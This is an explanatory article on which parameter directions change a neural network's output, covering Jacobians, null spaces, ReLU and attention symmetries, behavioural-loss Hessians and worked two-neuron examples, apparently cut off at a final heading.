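# Which parameter directions change a neural network's output: perturbation sensitivity and the near-null space

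## Parameters, directions and outputs

An artificial neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters so that the network turns an input, such as an image or text, into a useful output. A trained network usually has far more parameters than any one output depends on, so many joint changes to the parameters don't change the output. A direction is a joint change to the parameters in fixed proportions, and the network's sensitivity along a direction is how much the output changes per unit of movement along that direction. The directions whose effect on the outputs stays below a chosen threshold, over a chosen sample of inputs, span the network's near-null space. Researchers study sensitivity and the near-null space to compress networks and, increasingly, to learn which parts of a network perform which computations.

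### The network as a function

Write the network as $f(x, W)$, where $x$ is the input and $W$ stands for all the parameters together. In a feedforward network, the plainest kind, the computation runs through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function to every number that results. *Neural Networks as Local-to-Global Computations* (2026) writes the step for layer $\ell$ as

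$$z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} a^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}, \qquad a^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z^{(\ell)}).$$

The numbers in $a$ are the activations and those in $z$ the pre-activations. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function $\max(z, 0)$: it passes a positive number through and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron with a negative pre-activation is therefore off for that input and contributes nothing to the next layer. As long as the pattern of on and off neurons stays the same, the whole network is just a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Transformers, the networks behind language models, add attention layers, which carry information from one position in a text to another, but most of their parameters sit in weight matrices too. (As the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes, people often say "weights" for all the parameters, biases included.)

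The weight matrices can be unrolled into one long list of numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats that list as a vector in parameter space, which has one coordinate per weight, so a trained network is one point in that space. The space is large even for small networks. The four-layer language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has 67 million parameters. A perturbation is a step away from the network's point, with a direction and a size.

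Three weights are enough to see how this works. Take a network with two input numbers, one hidden ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, one outgoing weight $v = 3$, and no biases:

$$f(x, W) = v \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2).$$

This network is the point $(2, 1, 3)$ in a three-dimensional parameter space. On the input $(1, 1)$ the pre-activation is 3 and the output is 9.

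### Why directions and not single weights

On the input $(1, 1)$, this network's output depends on all three weights, and raising any one of them by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3. But raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount, whatever its size, leaves the pre-activation at 3 and the output at exactly 9. So $(1, -1, 0)$ is a null direction on this input, even though changing either $w_1$ or $w_2$ alone changes the output.

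Which directions are null depends on the input. On $(1, -1)$, the same step of 0.1 changes the output from 3 to 3.6. On $(-1, -1)$, the neuron is off, so no small change to any of the three weights affects the output.

Trained networks have the same feature on a larger scale. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that in an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer), the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect the output only through their product. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse can therefore change every entry without changing the function, which testing the entries one at a time would not reveal.

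Such exact symmetries are not the only reason to study directions rather than individual weights. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), Hassibi and Stork examined how a trained network's error rises as its weights move away from their trained values. In every problem they tried, the directions of fastest and slowest rise were strongly skewed relative to the individual weights, each mixing many of them. They had more or less expected the directions to line up with single weights. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology* describes the same skew in models of biochemical networks, so it is not peculiar to neural networks. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026), Matveev, Esser and colleagues compared the number of directions a network needs with the number of weights that standard pruning methods keep. They concluded that the redundancy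 lies in directions that are not visible from individual weights and neurons. Their networks were small, but the reasoning does not obviously depend on size.

### Gradients, Jacobians and eigenvectors

The gradient of an output with respect to the parameters lists how fast the output changes as each parameter moves on its own. For the three-weight network on the input $(1, 1)$, it is $(3, 3, 3)$. The effect of a small step in any direction is found by multiplying the step and the gradient entry by entry and adding the products. For the direction $(1, -1, 0)$, this gives $3 - 3 + 0 = 0$.

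This only works for small steps, so whether a direction counts as harmless can depend on how far one moves along it. The direction $(1, 0, -1)$ also gives zero, but the output after a step of size $t$ is $(3 + t)(3 - t) = 9 - t^2$. A step of 0.1 lowers the output by only 0.01, while a step of 1 lowers it by 1.

A network with several outputs has a gradient for each, and the matrix with these gradients as its rows is the Jacobian. One can stack the gradients for several inputs in the same way. For the inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ the rows are $(3, 3, 3)$ and $(3, -3, 1)$. Multiplying this matrix by the direction $(1, -1, 0)$ gives $(0, 6)$, which means no change in the output for the first input and a large change for the second.

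With one input, the example's null directions form a plane. With both inputs, they form a line, the multiples of $(2, 1, -3)$. Moving along this direction increases the two incoming weights in proportion and reduces the outgoing weight to compensate. The direction remains null because of a symmetry in which doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) count this rescaling as a generic freedom of any ReLU layer.

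Eigenvectors sort parameter directions by how much they affect the output. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor. Multiplying every entry of the gradient $(3, 3, 3)$ by every entry gives a three-by-three matrix of nines. This matrix sends $(1, 1, 1)$ to $(27, 27, 27)$, so $(1, 1, 1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 27. It sends every vector at right angles to $(1, 1, 1)$ to zero. For this input, the sensitivity along $(1, 1, 1)$ is therefore the square root of 27, about 5.2, and the sensitivity along any direction in the plane at right angles to it is zero.

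That square root also appears in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007), which describes contours around the fitted parameters, each joining points where the model's behaviour has changed by the same amount. Near the centre, the contours are ellipses whose axes are the eigenvectors, short along the "stiff" directions and long along the "sloppy" ones. In the biochemical models that the paper examines, the eigenvalues span a factor of more than a million, so the ellipses are over a thousand times as long as they are wide. Fitting a plane to data, by contrast, gives eigenvalues of roughly equal size. Trained neural networks have widely spread eigenvalues too. According to Huang and Deng's review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), studies that measure the curvature of the training loss consistently find a few large eigenvalues and a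 great many near zero.

The matrix of nines is also an example of a rank-one matrix, one whose rows are all multiples of a single row. Any such matrix is the outer product of two vectors. For instance, $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$ give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

As part of a weight matrix, this rank-one piece computes a single number from the incoming activations, $3a_1 + 4a_2$, and passes on that multiple of $(1, 2)$. If the activations are $(4, -3)$, the number is zero and the piece has no effect. In a fully connected layer, the gradient of one output number with respect to the weight matrix, on one input, always has this rank-one form, because it is the outer product of the incoming activations and the output's sensitivities to the next pre-activations. Rank-one matrices also take little memory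 to store, which is why the 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues uses them to build its parameter components (the vectors in parameter space into which it splits a network).

One more tool is a measure of how far an output has moved. Squared difference will do when the outputs are ordinary numbers. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and there the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

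$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

with $p$ the original distribution and $q$ the perturbed one. If the original network gives two words even odds and the perturbed network gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the example gives 0.37, so it is not a distance in the strict sense, but it does the job of one.

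### History

Interest in unneeded parameters began with compression. In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, took a digit-recognition network of about 2,600 parameters and used second derivatives to estimate which ones they could remove with the least increase in error. With 60 per cent of them removed, the retrained network did almost as well. Hassibi and Stork then adjusted the remaining weights at every deletion, which cut one network, trained on a benchmark built from logical rules, from 58 weights to 14. They thought the smaller network was simple enough for existing methods to recover the rules from it, an early hint that pruning could help interpretability. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, searched instead for flat minima, large connected regions of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant,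 and argued that networks found there overfit less. Researchers still debate that link, partly because rescaling a ReLU network can change its curvature arbitrarily without changing its function. Sumio Watanabe has worked for over two decades on a more general theory, singular learning theory. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) calls a statistical model regular only if different parameters always give different predictions and every direction of change in the parameters has a first-order effect on those predictions. Neural networks are not regular, and Watanabe's theory replaces the raw parameter count with a quantity that accounts for this. Most of its results concern Bayesian inference rather than the gradient-based training used for neural networks, though *You Are What You Eat* (2025) reports that the theory has been a useful guide in practice.

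### The idea for a single input

All of this older work is about which parameters matter on average over a training set. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, consider one input at a time. They assume that, for a given input, many components of a model's parameters are not used to compute the output. Moving the parameters along those components does not change the output, while moving them along the components that are used does. Their method for finding such directions uses squared error on toy networks and KL divergence on a language model and an image classifier.

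Some of this follows from counting alone. If a network has $N$ parameters and its output consists of $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $N$, the Jacobian on one input has at least $N - m$ independent null directions. A network with millions of parameters and a few thousand output numbers must therefore have a very large null space on any single input, whatever it has learned. The stronger claim, which could be false, is that the parameters split into components that each affect the output on only some inputs, and that the same few components are repeatedly active together. If every input used all the parameters, networks would have no separable parts to find. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 paper and assume some modularity. They give two ways for parameters to be inactive: the current activations may be zero along the directions the weights read from, or a ReLU neuron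 may be off.

Components can share weights. Chrisman and colleagues think a real network is highly unlikely to use a separate set of weights for each computation, because few computations would then fit. They expect the directions to overlap, so that a single weight contributes to many of them.

This matters most to people working on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the algorithms that networks learn. They need to break a network into parts, but the obvious choices have worked poorly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse. The most popular alternative is to look for meaningful directions among the activations. But the parameters and nonlinearities together implement the network's mechanisms,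 which act on the activations.

Redundancy makes a network's parameters hard to interpret directly. If many settings of the weights give the same function, much of what one sees in any particular setting depends only on where training happened to stop. Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) argue that parameters with no role in the computation obscure the structure that performs it, and that a description that ignores these degrees of freedom should be easier to interpret. They support this with a heuristic argument and some evidence that such descriptions have fewer interactions between their parts. Training also leaves behind parts that make the network perform worse. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, removing certain parts improves the loss.

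## Directions that leave the output for one input unchanged

The three-weight network has only one hidden neuron, so it cannot show part of a network working while another part is idle. Two hidden neurons are enough for that. Take

$$f(x) = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = (3, 5),$$

where the weight $W_{ij}$ connects input number $j$ to neuron $i$. There are six parameters and no biases.

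On the input $x = (1, 0)$ the pre-activations are $(1, -1)$. The first neuron is on, the second is off, and the output is 3. On $x' = (0, 1)$ the pre-activations are $(2, 1)$, both neurons are on, and the output is $3 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 1 = 11$. The gradients are:

| Input | Output | $W_{11}$ | $W_{12}$ | $W_{21}$ | $W_{22}$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = (1, 0)$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
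| $x' = (0, 1)$ | 11 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The weight $W_{22}$ is inert on $x$, yet on $x'$ the output is more sensitive to it than to any other weight.

### The definition

Write $J(x)$ for the Jacobian on the input $x$. A direction $d$ is null on $x$ if

$$J(x)\,d = 0.$$

In the example, $J(x)$ is the single row $(3, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)$. So $d$ is null on $x$ exactly when its $v_1$ entry is $-3$ times its $W_{11}$ entry. Its other four entries can be anything.

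The definition needs derivatives, and ReLU has none at zero. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) shows that for almost every setting of the parameters, the Jacobian is well defined at almost every input. One exception is a single ReLU neuron with its weight and bias both at zero, which has no Jacobian at any input.

Any direction is the sum of a null part and a part perpendicular to the null space, and only the perpendicular part changes the output to first order. For example, the direction that raises only $W_{11}$ is the sum of $(0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0)$, which points along the gradient, and $(0.1, 0, 0, 0, -0.3, 0)$, which is null. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) makes the same split over a whole training set, calling movements in the null space reparameterisations and movements perpendicular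 to it functional changes.

In trained networks, too, the directions that leave the output unchanged depend on the input. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, trained a network with 4,810 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. They found about 3,000 directions in which a small change to the starting weights carries through training almost unaltered. Moving the final weights one unit along such a direction had virtually no effect on the predictions for test images, but on images of white noise it had roughly as much effect as a step in other directions. A weight connected to a pixel that is blank in every digit would behave like this, just as $W_{12}$ has no effect on the output for $x$.

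### How many directions are null

The null space is large whenever a network has far more parameters than outputs. With $P$ parameters and $k$ outputs, $J(x)$ has $k$ rows, so its rank is at most $k$ and its null space has at least $P - k$ dimensions. That is five of the six dimensions in the example, and more than 99.9 per cent of the dimensions in a language model with 67 million parameters and 50,000 possible next tokens.

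The null space can have more than $P - k$ dimensions. Grigsby and colleagues describe a network with one input number $z$, four parameters and two outputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$. When $z$ is negative, both neurons are off and all four dimensions are null. Three are null when $z$ is between 0 and 1, and two are null when $z$ is above 1. Grigsby and colleagues call the rank of $J(x)$ the "stochastic functional dimension", after stochastic gradient descent. This is the usual training method, and it updates the parameters on a few examples at a time. If it uses only one example, the update is confined to directions that change the output on that example.

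### A random direction is almost never null

Even when more than 99.9 per cent of the dimensions are null, a random direction has probability zero of being null, unless every entry of $J(x)$ is zero. Similarly, a flat sheet has two of the three dimensions of the room it is in, but an arrow pointing in a random direction has probability zero of lying exactly in the sheet.

One can work out how much a random direction matters. Let $d$ be a random direction of length 1, with all directions equally likely, and take a step of size $s$ along it. To first order, the expected squared change in the output is

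$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\,s\,d\|^2 = \frac{s^2\,\|J(x)\|_F^2}{P},$$

where $\|J(x)\|_F^2$, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $J(x)$. To see why, expand the left-hand side into products of pairs of entries of $d$. A product of two different entries averages to zero, because each entry is as likely to be positive as negative. The square of any one entry averages $1/P$, because the $P$ squares add up to 1.

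Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, do the same algebra for Gaussian noise added to a network's input, and interpret the Frobenius norm as average-case sensitivity. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses a random vector whose entries are each plus or minus one. The algebra holds for any random vector whose entries are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variance.

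For the two-neuron network on $x$, the squared norm of the gradient is $9 + 1 = 10$, so the expected squared change is $10s^2/6$. A random step of size 0.1 typically changes the output by about 0.13, compared with 0.32 for a step of the same size along the gradient. On $x'$ the squared norm is 39, and the changes are 0.25 for the random step and 0.62 for the gradient step.

The division by $P$ makes a large difference in large networks. For a single output number, the typical sensitivity along a random direction is $1/\sqrt{P}$ times the sensitivity along the gradient, or about one part in 8,000 for 67 million parameters. Most directions therefore change the output very little per unit of distance. But people who add random noise to a network usually fix the amount of noise per weight, not the length of the whole step. If each weight gets independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,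 the step has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{P}$, which is about 8 when $\sigma = 0.001$ and there are 67 million weights. The $P$ then cancels, so the expected squared change in the output is $\sigma^2 \|J(x)\|_F^2$.

Noise of this kind does change what language models write. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola added random noise to the weights of models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. A typical perturbation made a model better at some tasks and worse at others. When they kept the best perturbed copies and combined their answers by vote, accuracy often rose substantially. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains and found that the noise need not cover the whole network. On an arithmetic puzzle, voting among fifty copies of a 7-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 66.6 to 90.8 per cent.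 Adding noise to only one component of the first block of layers gave at least 85 per cent of that gain. Voting would not have raised accuracy if all fifty copies had given the original answers, so even noise confined to one component must have changed the outputs.

Dufour and colleagues also show that, to first order, small weight noise acts by shifting the logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. Adding random noise directly to the logits instead of the weights worked as well or better on most reasoning tasks. This result weakens Gan and Isola's explanation of the gains, that specialised models lie close to the original in parameter space, but it doesn't affect the point about null directions.

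A benchmark score can stay the same while a model's output changes, because it records only whether each answer passes. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved several language models along random directions and found that benchmark scores stayed exactly the same up to a certain distance, then collapsed. For one 7-billion-parameter model on a safety benchmark, they found with 99 per cent confidence that over 90 per cent of directions leave the score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. These directions were not null, since measures based on the model's probabilities changed smoothly and the generated sentences often changed while the final answer stayed correct. Along the worst direction they found, the smallest step they tried destroyed every ability they measured. Such a large gap between typical and worst directions is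 expected from the factor of $1/\sqrt{P}$.

### Two ways for a weight to have no effect

The zeros in the table have two causes, and the outer-product form of the gradient separates them. Let $a$ be the activations that enter a weight matrix $W$ on a given input, and let $g$ be the output's sensitivities to the pre-activations that come out. If $W$ changes by $\Delta W$, the output changes, to first order, by

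$$g \cdot (\Delta W\, a).$$

A change can fail to matter because the product $\Delta W\,a$ is zero, or because that product is non-zero only where $g$ is zero.

In the first case, the change to the weights acts only on directions at right angles to the activations. On $x = (1, 0)$ the second input number is zero, so $W_{12}$ multiplies zero, and raising it from 2 to 1,000 would still leave the output at 3. Changes of this kind have exactly no effect at any size, since $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa$. A matrix that turns 1,000 activations into 1,000 pre-activations has a million entries, and for one input these changes span 999,000 dimensions.

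*AlphaEdit* (2024), a model-editing method, uses such directions to change a fact stored in a language model without disturbing others. It collects the activations for the facts to keep as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, then projects the planned weight change so that its product with $K_0$ is zero. With many inputs, the activations tend to fill the whole space. *BetaEdit* (2026) points out that in practice no non-zero change satisfies the condition exactly, so the method has to use an approximate null space, and the edits disturb the other facts more and more as they accumulate. In the two-neuron network, the two inputs $x$ and $x'$ already fill the space, so only the zero change to $W$ gives zero on both.

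A transformer applies the same weight matrix at every position in a text, so a change to the matrix is sure to leave the network's output the same if its product with the activations is zero at every position, but not if it is zero at only some of them. Fewer changes meet this condition for a long passage than for one word.

In the second case, the weights feed a ReLU that is off. The second neuron has a pre-activation of $-1$ on $x$. Small changes to $W_{21}$ alter the pre-activation, but the ReLU still returns zero. Grigsby and colleagues prove that the output has zero derivative with respect to every weight into or out of an off neuron. The outgoing weight, $v_2$ in the example, is an instance of the first case one layer later, because it multiplies an activation of zero.

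A weight can have a zero gradient for different reasons on different inputs. $W_{21}$ has a zero gradient on $x$ because its neuron is off, and on $x'$ because the input component it multiplies is zero. Both reasons apply to $W_{22}$ on $x$.

*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) gives the norm of the gradient for a weight matrix as the norm of $g$ times the norm of $a$. A layer can therefore be insensitive because its activations are small or because later layers barely respond to it. For the matrix $W$ in the example, the gradient norm is $3 \times 1 = 3$ on $x$ and $\sqrt{34} \times 1 \approx 5.8$ on $x'$.

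These two mechanisms do not account for every null direction. On $x$, four of the five null dimensions come from inert weights: $W_{12}$, $W_{21}$, $W_{22}$ and $v_2$. The fifth combines changes to $W_{11}$ and $v_1$ that cancel in the output, although the output depends on both weights. On $x'$ only $W_{11}$ and $W_{21}$ are inert, and the other three null dimensions combine changes to the four weights in use. For example, raising $W_{12}$ by 5 and lowering $W_{22}$ by 3 increases the first neuron's contribution to the output by 15 and decreases the second's by 15. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) works out the null space on one input for a small network that uses softplus, a smoothed ReLU that is never completely off, so the null directions there do not come from inactive neurons.

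An interpretability researcher looking for the parts of a network that an input doesn't use wants to find the inert weights, or their equivalent in some rotated set of coordinates. The condition $J(x)d = 0$ does not distinguish these from the trades, which are also null but involve weights that the input does use.

### Changing weights and changing activations

In related experiments, researchers perturb the activations instead of the weights. They run a model on some text, add a vector to the activations at one layer, and measure how much the later layers or the output change. On a single input, the two kinds of experiment are closely linked, because changing $W$ by $\Delta W$ only adds the vector $\Delta W\,a$ to the pre-activations.

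Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, express the link as an identity. Let $\phi$ be a vector of features computed from an input, $w$ the weights that read it, and $g$ the rest of the network (here a function, not the sensitivities above). For any square matrix $A$,

$$g\big(w(\phi + A\phi)\big) = g\big((w + wA)\phi\big).$$

The left side perturbs the features and the right side perturbs the weights. If $\phi$ is nonzero, we can choose $A$ to produce any shift in the features. So on one input, a change to the weights can reproduce any activation perturbation.

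Many different weight changes produce the same shift in the activations after $W$. On $x$, only the first column of $\Delta W$ has any effect, so no intervention on those activations can reveal whether the second column has changed.

A weight change and an activation shift that have the same effect on one input can have different effects on another. Raising $W_{11}$ by 0.5 adds $(0.5, 0)$ to the pre-activations on $x$ and moves the output from 3 to 4.5, but it does not change the output on $x'$. Adding $(0.5, 0)$ directly to the pre-activations has the same effect on $x$, but it raises the output on $x'$ from 11 to 12.5. An activation experiment tests how the later layers respond to a shift. The effect of a weight change depends on that response and on the activations that the changed weights multiply.

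In 2024, Stefan Heimersheim studied "activation plateaus" by rotating activations from an early layer of GPT-2, a small language model, in random directions. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When the starting point was a random vector instead, the output changed straight away. Heimersheim also found that rotating towards another real activation changed the output sooner than rotating in a random direction, but later lost confidence in that result because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, by Lee and Heimersheim, introduced a better baseline of random directions.

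In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) built directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activations towards one such direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two. If the model responded only to the overall size of a perturbation, suitably scaled, the angles at which the response passes a threshold would trace an ellipse. Instead, activations had to be rotated further towards the mixtures than an ellipse predicts. This held in six language models, but not with random directions. They interpret this as a sign that later layers correct small errors while letting through changes along directions that represent concepts. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) also proposes error correction, and reports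 that activations from real text lie in distinct basins, unlike synthetic activations with a similar distribution.

Activation plateaus, where small shifts in activations barely change the output, may also explain why some weight changes have little effect, though they don't identify which weights are in use. A weight change shifts the activations that later layers receive, so if the shift is small enough to stay within a plateau, the output should barely change. The sensitivity would then be small but not zero, and it would not stay small for larger steps.

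### Small steps and large steps

In the three-weight network, a null direction could still change the output over a larger step. In the two-neuron network this happens in two ways.

First, raise $W_{11}$ by $t$ and lower $v_1$ by $3t$. This direction is null on $x$, but the output is

$$(1 + t)(3 - 3t) = 3 - 3t^2.$$

The output has fallen only to 2.97 at $t = 0.1$, but it is zero at $t = 1$. The settings that keep the output at 3 form the curve $W_{11} v_1 = 3$, and a straight line stays close to this curve only for a short distance. Moving along the curve to $W_{11} = 2$ and $v_1 = 1.5$ instead keeps the output at exactly 3.

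The second derivative of the output along this direction is $-6$, which shows that the output does change. But the squared change in the output is $9t^4$, whose second derivative at $t=0$ is zero. A search for flat directions that relies on the curvature of squared error would therefore wrongly count this direction as flat. Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) warn more generally that higher-order terms can still change the loss where the second-order term vanishes.

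If $W_{21}$ alone increases from $-1$ to $0.5$, the output on $x$ stays the same until $W_{21}$ reaches zero. The second neuron then turns on, and the output rises at a rate of 5 per unit of $W_{21}$, reaching 5.5. Derivatives at the starting point cannot predict this increase, because those of every order with respect to $W_{21}$ are zero there.

One can still say how far it is safe to go. An off neuron with pre-activation $-z$ stays off as long as the change to its incoming weights is shorter than $z / \|a\|$. In the example that distance is 1. A neuron that is only just off on some input has a much smaller margin, and a gradient of zero does not distinguish it from one that is far from turning on. (With $W_{12}$ there is no limit, because on $x$ it multiplies zero.)

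The difference between small and large steps causes problems for one method of estimating a network's uncertainty, which draws random weights from a Gaussian centred on the trained ones and measures how much the predictions vary. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* attributes the poor fit of such samples to null directions. Moving along these directions does not change the output of a linear approximation of the network, but it does change the real network's predictions.

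A neuron turning on does not always make the output jump, though. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually moved a transformer's activations from those of one prompt to those of another. Hundreds or thousands of units switched sign, but the path typically crossed only one boundary where the output changed sharply. On either side of that boundary, small changes had little effect. The experiments changed activations rather than parameters, but they make it plausible that most individual switches in a large network barely affect the output, and that a few steps, no larger than the rest, account for most of the change.

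## Directions that are flat across a dataset

A parameter direction that is null on one input may change the output on another. Finding directions that leave the output unchanged across a dataset requires a quantity that combines the changes on all its inputs.

### The behavioural loss

Write $\theta$ for all the parameters together and $\theta^*$ for their values in the original network. The behavioural loss of a setting $\theta$, over $n$ inputs, is half the mean squared difference between its outputs and the original ones:

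$$L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|f(x_i,\theta)-f(x_i,\theta^*)\|^2.$$

Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) proposed this loss for interpretability, without the factor of 1/2. That factor only cancels a factor of 2 later. For language models, they suggest KL divergence instead of squared difference.

Unlike the behavioural loss, the training loss compares the outputs with the correct answers, so it can stay the same when the outputs change. Suppose the correct answer on two inputs is 0 and a network outputs 1 and 2. A change to the weights that turns these into 2 and 1 leaves the mean squared error at 2.5 but raises the behavioural loss from 0 to 0.5. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give a more systematic case. Some training losses depend only on inner products between the outputs for pairs of inputs, so all the outputs can be rotated together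 without changing the loss.

A trained network is also seldom exactly at a minimum of the training loss, so the loss usually has a slope there and some directions lower it. The behavioural loss is zero at $\theta^*$ and never negative, so the original network is always at a minimum of this loss, however badly trained. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses KL divergence in a similar way to study networks far from any minimum of the training loss.

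One drawback is that the behavioural loss penalises every change in the outputs, including corrections. If deleting a leftover from training makes a network more accurate, the behavioural loss still rises.

### The Hessian is an average over inputs

For a small step $d$ away from $\theta^*$, the output on $x$ changes by about $J(x)d$. Putting this into the behavioural loss gives

$$L_B(\theta^*+d) \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|J(x_i)\,d\|^2 = \tfrac12\, d^\top H d, \qquad H = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(x_i)^\top J(x_i).$$

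The behavioural Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_B$ at $\theta^*$. For a unit vector $d$, $d^\top H d$ is both the curvature of $L_B$ along $d$ and the mean squared sensitivity over the dataset.

Every term in the sum is a square, so the terms cannot cancel, and $d^\top H d$ is zero only if $J(x_i)d = 0$ on every input. The null space of $H$ therefore contains exactly the directions that are null on all the inputs. This need not hold for the Hessian of the training loss, which has a second term that multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to each output by that output's second derivatives (Arjevani, 2026, *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*). This term can be negative and offset the first. For the behavioural loss, those slopes are zero at $\theta^*$, so the second term is zero.

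In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the gradients on $x = (1,0)$ and $x' = (0,1)$ are $(3,0,0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,3,0,5,2,1)$. $H$ is a six-by-six matrix, but its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the much smaller matrix of inner products between the gradients, divided by $n$:

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 2 \\ 2 & 39\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two nonzero eigenvalues of $H$ are about 19.57 and 4.93, and the other four are zero. The two gradients are nearly at right angles, so these eigenvalues are close to 39/2 and 10/2, the values each input would contribute alone. A step of 0.1 along the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue raises the behavioural loss by about 0.098, and the same step along the other raises it by about 0.025.

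These four directions span the null space:

| Direction | $W_{11}$ | $W_{12}$ | $W_{21}$ | $W_{22}$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the first neuron | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Rescale the second neuron | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Change $W_{21}$ alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade $W_{12}$ against $W_{22}$ | 0 | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The rescalings come from a symmetry of ReLU, so they are null on every input, but the other two directions are null only because of which inputs the dataset contains. If we add the inputs $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, $H$ gains two nonzero eigenvalues and only the rescalings remain in its null space.

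### Symmetries that hold on every input

For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weights $v$, the rescaling direction is $(w, -v)$. There is one for each neuron. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and call a setting of the parameters regular if these are the only directions that are null on all inputs. Settings with a dead neuron, or with two neurons that compute the same feature, are not regular and have additional null directions. (Swapping two neurons also preserves the function, but it is a jump to a distant point, so it adds no direction.)

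Attention layers have larger symmetries. A head's value and output matrices matter only through their product, so multiplying $W_V$ by any invertible matrix $C$ and $W_O$ by $C^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. For a head of width $d$, $C$ has $d^2$ entries, which gives $d^2$ null directions. The query and key matrices, which set how much the head takes from each position, also matter only through their product, which gives another $d^2$. GPT-2 small has 144 heads of width 64, so the two symmetries together account for about 1.2 million null directions, equal to only about 1 per cent of its 124 million parameters.

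Zhao and colleagues list several more symmetries. A batch-normalisation layer cancels the overall scale of the weights that feed it. Adding the same constant to all the logits does not change the output of the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. In feedforward tanh networks, under certain conditions, two parameter settings that give the same function differ only by reordering neurons and flipping signs. ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries, beyond rescaling and reordering neurons. For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(az+b)$ outputs zero for every $z$ when $(a,b)$ is $(0,0)$ or $(0,-1)$, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other. Experiments by Grigsby and others suggest that hidden symmetries become rarer as layers get wider and more common as networks get deeper.

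### Directions that the data leave free

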